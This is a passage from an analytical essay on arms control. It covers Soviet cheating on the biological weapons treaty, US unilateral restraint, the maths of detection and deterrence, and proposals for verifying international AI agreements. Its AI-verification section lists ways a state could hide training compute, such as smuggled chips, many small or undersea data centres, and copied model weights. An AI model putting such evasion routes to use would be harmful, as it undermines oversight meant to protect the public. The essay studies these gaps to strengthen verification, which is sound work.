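Meselson reviewed the American intelligence and was sceptical. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and they contained no evidence of the intestinal form of the disease, which made him doubt how much the sources knew. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk had also noticed nothing unusual that April.

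After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson went to Sverdlovsk with a team to investigate. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. They concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility. Meselson's earlier doubts had been reasonable given the evidence, but the American agencies had been right.

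The study identified the source of the anthrax but could not show on its own that the facility was making weapons, since the treaty allows work on defences. For evidence that it was, Western governments relied mainly on people who had worked in the programme.

### Defectors and denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Internal Soviet papers that the journalist David Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging a little information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict years of Soviet claims to have no biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry dropped the idea within a day. In the spring the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal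 protest in Moscow. That summer, the papers show, a group of officials drafted talking points for the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to use with his American counterpart, including the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

British and American leaders and diplomats raised the subject as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the programme existed and denied it anyway. But the military was lying to Gorbachev too, and he was losing control of the country.

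Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, became the leader of an independent Russia and admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. He promised to end it. Another insider, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected that year and gave further details. In September Russia agreed to open its military biological sites to British and American visitors. But Yeltsin left the officials who had run the programme in their jobs, and Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Outsiders got to see the Biopreparat and agricultural sites because Western aid helped convert them to civilian work. The three main military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and nobody outside could say whether the programme had ended. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again claimed that the Soviet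 Union had worked only on defence.

### Why did the Soviet Union cheat?

The Soviet records from around 1971 are still secret, and the scientists who later gave interviews were too junior to know how the leaders decided, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

The simplest explanation for the secret Soviet arsenal is greed, in Glaser's sense. Zilinskas quotes a remark attributed to Brezhnev at a Politburo meeting in 1971, that the Soviet Union would go along with the capitalists for a while but continue its military programmes and later "gain the upper hand". A secret arsenal can't deter anyone, so the planners must have valued it mainly for fighting a war. That doesn't prove they wanted to start one. A frightened state might have wanted the weapons too, although not necessarily because it feared American biological weapons. The General Staff thought the United States was ahead in strategic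 weapons, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese ones along the border in 1969. Many of the scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought the weapons were meant for China.

Another possibility is that Soviet leaders did not believe Nixon. The Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans had closed their military sites but moved the offensive work to universities and companies, a claim that no tour of an empty laboratory could have disproved. But Zilinskas thinks top intelligence officials must have known the American programme was over. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme between 1971 and 1992, yet the Soviet programme continued throughout. Disbelief may have made the expansion easier to approve, but it doesn't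 explain why the programme lasted so long.

American intelligence may have encouraged that disbelief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history of the Soviet programme that it may have led the Soviet Union to expand its work on anthrax, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Two years later Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to break the treaty. He found no mention of it in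 the Central Committee papers he had seen, but they date from 1986 onwards and so are little evidence of the reasoning in 1971. The deception may have expanded the anthrax work without being the reason for the whole programme. Either way it was reckless, because it undermined the example Nixon was trying to set.

The best-supported explanation is that several powerful people stood to benefit. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to Brezhnev, wanted money for Soviet biology, which was far behind the West. He supposedly said that the party's leaders would not pay for ten medicines but would fully support anyone who offered them one weapon. The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists interviewed said Ovchinnikov did the most to win political support for the new programme.

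Ovchinnikov had an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological programme. In the late 1960s some officials in the Defence Ministry thought the programme was achieving nothing and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Nixon's decision may well have strengthened their case. Smirnov probably replied that the Americans were lying, and military intelligence tended to exaggerate American capabilities. The Politburo left most military questions to the Defence Ministry, and so few people knew about the biological programme that hardly anyone could argue against it.

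American restraint therefore seems to have given Soviet sceptics of the programme an argument, but they lost. They might have done better if the United States had been able to prove that it had stopped, or if American intelligence had not spread claims that it had not. But the programme's strong supporters wanted it for their own reasons, and there is little sign that better proof would have changed their minds.

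### Was the United States worse off?

Someone who favours preparedness could fairly call this a disaster. The United States disarmed while its main rival built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and took more than fifteen years to notice how large that programme was. NATO countries would have been badly prepared for a biological attack. Nixon had also given up his best bargaining chip before the treaty negotiations began. He might instead have offered to destroy the American weapons in return for inspections.

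The American programme was probably less useful as a bargaining chip than it looks, because the Soviet Union was also refusing inspections on its territory in other arms talks. It is also hard to see how keeping the programme would have made the United States safer. The two countries' programmes had coexisted for a quarter of a century, so American biological weapons had not persuaded Moscow to stop. They would not have protected anyone from infection, and the United States could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. It lacked good intelligence and defences, and Nixon's decision allowed it to work on both.

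In stag hunt terms, the United States stood to lose very little by holding back alone, because it had nuclear weapons. Restraint was therefore a good bet even if Nixon hardly trusted the Soviet Union.

Continuing American research would also have had drawbacks, because it might have helped the Soviet Union and taught other countries as well, as Meselson had feared. Leitenberg finds that virtually every line of research in the later Soviet programme followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. The Defense Department had carelessly published technical reports, and the Soviet Union apparently obtained copies.

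More than 180 countries have joined the convention. Most never wanted biological weapons, so it has had less effect than its membership suggests, and some of the others cheated. South Africa, a member, ran a secret programme in the 1980s, and so did Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it. The treaty did lead governments to hide their biological weapons, and a state can't threaten its neighbours with a weapon it hides. That benefit is modest, but the United States gave up little to get it.

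### Two later examples

Presidents have taken other unilateral steps since 1969, with different results. In 1991 George H. W. Bush withdrew most American tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range kind meant for use on or near a battlefield. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to carry out one type of anti-satellite test.

| Step | What the United States gave up | What it kept | Who followed | Could others see compliance? |
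|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Its biological weapons and all offensive work on them | Defensive research, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons | Most countries joined the 1972 treaty; the Soviet Union joined and cheated | Poorly, because weapons work can hide in ordinary laboratories |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Ground-launched weapons, and the deployment of tactical weapons at sea | Bombs for aircraft, some naval warheads in storage, and long-range nuclear forces | The Soviet Union, eight days later, and then Russia | Partly, because nobody inspected the stored or destroyed warheads |
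| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Tests that destroy a satellite with a missile launched from Earth | The right to develop such missiles, test them without hitting a satellite and use them in a war | 37 countries by January 2025, but not Russia, China or India | Yes, because a destructive test leaves debris that radar can track |

### Tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same, much as Osgood had recommended thirty years earlier. Gorbachev announced similar cuts on 5 October, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

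The Soviet leaders had their own reasons to agree. Sokov and Potter stress in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow feared losing control of its tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, where the Soviet Union was breaking up. Bush's offer let Gorbachev withdraw them without seeming to retreat alone. Both governments also left the decision to small groups of officials, which gave opponents little time to organise. In Washington, Bush's advisers kept the State Department out until the last moment.

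That same autumn, the Soviet Union was still hiding its biological programme. The same government, under the same leader, matched American restraint on tactical weapons while cheating on biological ones. Neither case justified concluding that Moscow was trustworthy or untrustworthy in general. Soviet leaders wanted the tactical weapons back in secure storage, whereas the people running the biological programme wanted to keep it going.

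The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons within a few years, much faster than they could have negotiated a treaty. But they arranged no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. The United States also kept withdrawn warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage as a hedge, and decided to retire them only in 2010.

### Anti-satellite tests

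In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, the Defense Department supported the pledge because American forces depend heavily on satellites and debris from a test threatens every country's satellites, including the tester's own.

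The United States gave up little by making the pledge. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) says the pledge confirmed what had been implicit American policy since 2008, when the United States last shot down a satellite. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the government had not stated any intention since the Cold War to field a missile built to destroy satellites, and that the pledge's wording leaves room to develop one. By Kydd's reasoning, a suspicious rival learns very little from a promise that is so easy to make.

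The states that mattered most, Russia, China and India, did not follow. They and the United States are the only countries that have ever destroyed a satellite in such a test, so none of the 37 countries that joined by January 2025 was giving up something it had done before. When the United Nations General Assembly called on every country to make the same commitment in December 2022, Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained.

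Russia and China have not gained much advantage from the American pledge either, because the United States can still develop these missiles and use them in a war. The pledge also depends less on trust than the ban on biological weapons does, since other countries would quickly detect the debris from a test that broke it.

Work on ways to disrupt or destroy satellites has continued to spread, according to New Space Economy's *Global Counterspace Capabilities 2026 and the Shift Toward Everyday Space Conflict* (2026), but armed forces in conflicts still mostly use methods that don't destroy them. The pledge explains little of this, because jamming a satellite is harder to trace to a government than firing a missile at it, and doesn't scatter debris into the path of that government's own satellites.

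## Can agreements hold against parties that mean to cheat?

In January 1961, while governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what they would do after detecting one. His earlier RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), had argued that the risk of detection deters only violators who expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that a government may cheat anyway if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

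Iklé doubted that most reactions would be strong enough to deter cheating. Economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. The injured country might hold back to protect its other dealings with the violator, and people elsewhere would soon forget the violation. A military response might only restore the balance from before the agreement. The violator could then think "heads you lose, tails we're even", since it would lose nothing even if it were caught. Iklé preferred a build-up large enough to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. But the injured country would then have to pay more for defence and accept a more intense arms race, which he called a "double sacrifice".

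### How likely detection has to be

In an invented case, a government gets 4 from complying with an agreement, 5 from cheating undetected and 1 from being caught. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth

5(1 − *d*) + *d* = 5 − 4*d*

on average. That is less than 4 when *d* is above 1/4, so inspectors can miss most violations and still deter cheating.

Agreements can hold against parties that mean to cheat only because the punishment is harsh. If the injured country just restores the old balance, and the violator considers that no worse than complying, being caught is worth 4 and even certain detection doesn't make cheating worse than complying. Deterrence is also harder when successful cheating brings a bigger gain. If undetected cheating were worth 20, because the weapon would let its owner dominate everyone else, the chance of detection would have to exceed 84 per cent to deter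 it.

The calculation also depends on the response arriving in time. Suppose a government's breakout time, the time it needs to build a decisive weapon once it starts to cheat, is six months. Inspectors usually take four months to notice, and other governments take three more to agree on a response and carry it out. The response comes a month too late, when the violator already has a weapon it can use to resist.

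Deterrence therefore depends on the chance of detecting a violation while there is still time to act. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching the violator eventually, but only a 20 per cent chance of catching it early enough, cheating is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2, and the violator is better off cheating. To deal with this problem in 1946, Lilienthal's consultants wanted to lengthen the breakout time by keeping dangerous plants out of national hands, and Baruch wanted to speed up the response by fixing the punishment in advance.

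Governments have often been slow to respond to violations. Roberts observes that countries take little interest in violations that don't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's. Governments may also doubt the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many American allies. Roberts is less pessimistic than Iklé because many treaties now have their own bodies for investigating complaints. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci also thought sanctions had helped bring North Korea to a deal in the 1990s, although North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

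### Can enemies make useful agreements?

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin thought agreements could hold even against parties that mean to cheat. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they describe arms control as an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy" (passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). They argue that enemies can cooperate without liking or trusting each other, because both may want to avoid a war that neither intends, spend less on weapons, and limit the damage if war comes. *The Future of Arms Control*, a journal article, makes the same case and adds that arms control might not even reduce the number of weapons. Henry Kissinger, writing at about the same time, wanted both superpowers to build retaliatory forces that could survive an attack, so that neither would gain by striking first.

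The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the hostility that makes countries want arms control also prevents them from agreeing on it (summarised in Payne, 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*). Once they become friendly, they can agree easily but no longer need to. On this view, arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) applies the argument to the present. The United States does not need a treaty with Britain or France. Trachtenberg thinks it can't get a useful one from Russia or China, because they want to overturn the international order that it wants to stabilise.

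Gray's argument fits the failure of 1946, when Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. But rivals often agree to limit some important weapons and not others. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles while their talks about anti-satellite weapons were getting nowhere. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that countries have agreed in both tense and calm times. A follower of Gray could reply that such agreements achieve little, and the Senate never ratified SALT II. Even so, hostility can't explain why the same two governments could agree about missiles but not about anti-satellite weapons.

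### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a government could remove the fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, so that fear alone is not enough to prevent an agreement. In their account, the government refuses because the inspectors would also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to allow enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather attack using what it has learned than keep the agreement.

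Suppose, in the earlier example, that the inspecting country gets 4 from keeping the agreement and 1 from attacking without any help from inspectors. Inspections that are more likely to detect cheating also reveal more of the other country's defences, so each ten percentage points added to the chance of detection raises the value of an attack by 0.5. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance of detection passes 60 per cent. Anything above 25 per cent deters cheating, so the two governments could agree on a level between 25 and 60 per cent. If each ten points added 1.5 instead, attacking would become the better choice above 20 per cent, before the inspections were good enough to deter cheating, and no level of inspection would suit both governments.

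Battleships were easy to limit because shipyards took years to build them, mostly in the open, and spies could count them. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, since a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors would find out how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down. Officials feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

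Iraq refused inspections for a similar reason in the 1990s. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to visit those offices because the same service had hidden the weapons programmes. But the United States was backing attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had grounds for keeping inspectors out. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the two countries would otherwise have avoided the 2003 war, but this is hard to know because some American officials also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons.

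Better-designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty allowed much less. Inspectors could watch one production plant, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet Union could have hidden some missiles elsewhere, but the American government judged that it would still catch any cheating that mattered. Coe and Vaynman also note that an agreement can work with looser inspection when each side keeps some weapons, because a few hidden ones then make less difference.

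Deciding how much inspection is enough is partly a political judgement. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Scientists had not worked out either number. The treaty signed that summer did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

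### Technologies with civilian uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, because this affects how closely inspectors have to look. They also asked how widely armies and businesses use each technology, because inspectors learn more secrets when a technology is widely used.

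| | Used for a few purposes | Used throughout the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian use | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles: agreements with few or no inspections |
| Hard to tell military from civilian use | Nuclear and chemical technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

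Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these combinations a "dead zone". Its one notable treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale. Satellites moved into the dead zone during the 1970s. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific satellite from one carrying a bomb. Later spacecraft could dock with another country's satellite to repair or sabotage it. By then the armed forces and private companies also relied heavily on satellites. That is why the superpowers could agree on missiles in 1979 but not on anti-satellite weapons.

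Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to separate, as Lilienthal's consultants had warned. But nuclear technology has few uses, and an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's defences. This helped make the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 possible. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants. In exchange they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. According to *Arms Control and Arms Race*, 188 of the 192 members of the United Nations had joined by 2007.

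West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections would make a Soviet attack less likely by showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was an improvement on Atoms for Peace, which had often relied on promises alone, but it still allowed countries to come close to a bomb. The State Department noted in 1968 that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would be "nearest to a military bomb capability". Iraq, a member, was very close to a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991 and had hidden much of its progress from American intelligence. North Korea joined, cheated and left. The treaty has worked well for the many governments that found the exchange worthwhile, but less well against the few that wanted a bomb more than anything it offered.

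### What inspectors could check in AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The difference between military and civilian AI may lie deep in the code, and governments will hesitate to show rivals the code of systems they use for almost everything. They advise regulating how countries use AI and leaving its development alone, although governments could then respond only after the damage had been done.

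That conclusion is persuasive for military uses of AI but less so for training the most capable models, which takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Daley places such training between missile silos and biotechnology. An outsider can see the building, but the same chips may be used for commercial, scientific and intelligence work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks for inspectors, checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is and checking that nobody is hiding more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and shows that most pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds the problem of what to do about a dangerous model that somebody has already trained.

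| What to check | How inspectors could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre | Thieves and smugglers could divert small numbers on the way |
| Chips already sold | Declarations, sales records and financial intelligence | Smuggled chips leave few records |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power use and building permits | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
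| Training runs | Logs kept by the chips, network taps, power meters, and repeating some of the work | Much of the equipment is unbuilt or untested |
| Staff | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Loyal employees may lie or keep quiet |
| Trained models | No known way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy | Anyone with access can copy the file |

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would work today, and that governments could halt production if it didn't.

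Checking declared training runs is harder but may become possible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which a monitor records timestamped, coded fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The owner can later be asked to show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. The monitor doesn't need to read the data, but the method can't find undeclared data centres.

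Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually have six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and spying need little new technology, so governments could start with those. But a determined government could probably get around the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially. For example, chips could record their own use, but a country would have to trust that a foreign manufacturer had not tampered with them.

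Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research organisation Epoch AI used public sources to locate 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and even the higher figure is less than half a per cent of the world's total.

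*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the sea floor as a possible place to hide data centres, though it is unclear whether anyone could build them there on the scale needed to train a leading model.

AI inspections could also run into the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Records of how a country uses its chips might reveal how a company trains its best models, or how quickly the country could mobilise the chips for military work. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that new technology doesn't necessarily make arms control easier, because the information that confirms compliance may also give a rival a military advantage. Daley describes a cycle that can follow, in which a government that fears spying releases less data, its rival becomes less sure that it is complying and asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows.

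Daley's remedy is monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying, and that lets the country check what the monitors have collected. Nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government. Daley also suggests a less ambitious agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without limiting them. This would give each country some warning, but a country that expected to win a lasting lead would have little reason to declare its runs.

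### How the window could close

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more capable AI. He argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to use that ability. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the requirement falls threefold a year and training takes equally long, the model will take 10,000 chips in just over two years. That is about the smallest cluster satellites can reliably find. At sixtyfold a year, the same drop would take less than seven months.

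Developers are also learning to split a training run among several sites, so a cheat might use many small data centres instead of one large one. Governments could monitor smaller sites, but they would have to inspect far more of them. They could also restrict research into more efficient training. Barnett thinks it would be difficult at present to recruit enough leading researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing. If AI systems take over the research, as several companies intend, governments will have fewer people to watch.

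The most abrupt change would come when somebody trained a dangerous model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps only a few, and the best openly available models fit into about one terabyte, which an ordinary portable drive can hold. Daley remarks that a system that detects forbidden training only after the owner has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Late detection also leaves fewer responses of the kind Iklé described. The injured country can't restore the earlier balance by making the violator give up the model, because it can't verify that the violator has deleted every copy. It would have to build a similar model itself, or use sabotage or force to try to stop the violator from using its model.

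Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and encourage small buyers to rent computing from large data centres instead of owning chips. Renting would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange, since countries would get the benefits of a technology without owning all the equipment. But the supplier could cut them off, which gives them a reason to want their own chips. Barnett admits that nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, and argues that this is a reason to act early. Tracking would help even governments that reject restraint, because they also need to know what their rivals can build.

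Governments would still have to let inspectors in. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces under the START treaties despite deep distrust. This precedent is encouraging, but those inspectors were counting missiles and warheads. Inspectors checking an AI agreement might need access to data centres that also do secret military work.

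### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after a three-day summit in Washington that September, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. The announcement gave few details.

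Neither the channel nor a dialogue lets either country verify what the other says. If an AI system caused damage across a border, a government could use the channel to say it had not ordered an attack, but the other government would have to trust that statement or rely on its own spies. The channel may still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as the direct line between Washington and Moscow was meant to do after 1963. Barnett suggests the two countries could also build up to inspections by telling each other where their main data centres are and what their latest systems can do.

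Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in 2026. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States has generally preferred non-binding measures.

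The talks have not yet produced any binding rules to verify. Compliance would be difficult to verify anyway, because the same drone can attack with or without human approval. An inspector would have to examine its software, which the owner could change as soon as the inspector left.

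## What helps against actors who cannot be deterred?

Treaties and threats of retaliation work mainly on governments, which can be found and have something to lose. These measures may do nothing to stop a small group that wants to kill a great many people.

In Schaub's formula for deterrence, the deterrent value of a threatened punishment is *qC*, the chance of retaliation times the harm it would do to the attacker. If nobody can tell who carried out an attack, *q* is close to zero. If the attackers expect to die, or own nothing valuable that could be bombed, *C* is small. A group that wants a catastrophe may even welcome retaliation, in which case *C* is negative and a more certain threat makes the attack more attractive.

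A low chance of success may not discourage such a group either. If it values success at 1,000 and holding back at zero, it will try even when a defence has cut that chance to 1 per cent. The defence is still well worth having, because 99 attempts in 100 fail.

### What limited Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best-documented group of this kind. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, traces it to a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one they should hasten. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary elections of 1990, when the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen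 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

The sect had turned to chemical weapons after failing with biological ones. Its several attempts to spread disease or poison in and around Tokyo apparently harmed no one, even though it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, millions of dollars to spend on weapons, and a biological programme run by someone with graduate training in virology.

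Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) concluded that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people had alleged. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed leading members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues published an expanded account in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). Danzig thought the sect lacked practical skill. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel".

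Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, blames the failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task. The sect moved quickly from one scheme to another and produced material in bulk without confirming that it was dangerous. It made so many mistakes that correcting any one of them would probably not have been enough. A more patient group with experienced specialists might avoid most of them.

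Aum also tried to avoid arrest, even though it wanted to bring about the end of the world. It did not order organisms from legitimate collections, presumably because investigators could have traced them. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud. The sect took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, and it did not revive the biological work until 1992.

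The police missed a better chance in 1993, when neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the sect's buildings. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. By then sect members had been killing defectors and critics for years. Bleek argues that a failed attack may be a warning of a more successful one.

Aum was one bizarre sect and is limited evidence about future groups, but its main weakness was a lack of expertise, and AI might supply some of that. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, in a safety document that Toner quotes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Written advice can't fully replace laboratory practice, but it could make a group like Aum less inept.

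### Four kinds of protection

If threats fail, defenders can still limit access to the means of attack, detect preparations, block the attack or recover from it.

| Measure | Against a biological attack | Against an AI-assisted cyberattack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access | Firms that make DNA to order screen customers and requests | Developers withhold a model or vet its users | It hampers legitimate work and fails once the means are common |
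| Detect preparations | Suppliers and neighbours report suspicions, and police follow them up | Developers watch for misuse of their models | A small group leaves few traces |
| Block the attack | Vaccines, masks and cleaner indoor air | Fixing software flaws and securing log-ins | Defenders have to protect many targets |
| Recover | Early disease detection, treatments and stockpiled equipment | Backups and rehearsed plans for restoring services | Some people suffer harm first |

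Several imperfect measures can add up to a good defence. If the first three each stop 80 per cent of the attempts that reach them, only 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get through all three. But this assumes that the measures fail independently. An insider who has lawful access and knows what the police look for may easily pass the first two, leaving only the third, and one in five such attempts would then succeed.

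Limiting access is usually the easiest of the four while few people have the technology. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that limiting access becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced AI, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They want governments to prepare society for dangerous systems as well as try to restrict them.

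### Speeding up defensive technology

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from other technologies. It doesn't require anyone to stop a dangerous technology permanently. A vaccine may save millions of people if it arrives a year before an engineered disease, but far fewer if it arrives a year later.

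Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors developed the idea in 2022. They distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology makes a risky technology less dangerous in itself, a defensive technology protects people from its effects, and a substitute provides the same benefits more safely. They suggested that research funders ask how a project would change the order in which technologies arrive, as well as whether the project itself is dangerous.

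Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar proposal in 2023, which he called "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. He wanted faster work on vaccines, air filtration, secure software and tools for checking information. He preferred defences that people can use without a central authority deciding who deserves protection, because that authority might become the threat. In 2025 he conceded that defence might not advance fast enough against superintelligent AI. He suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

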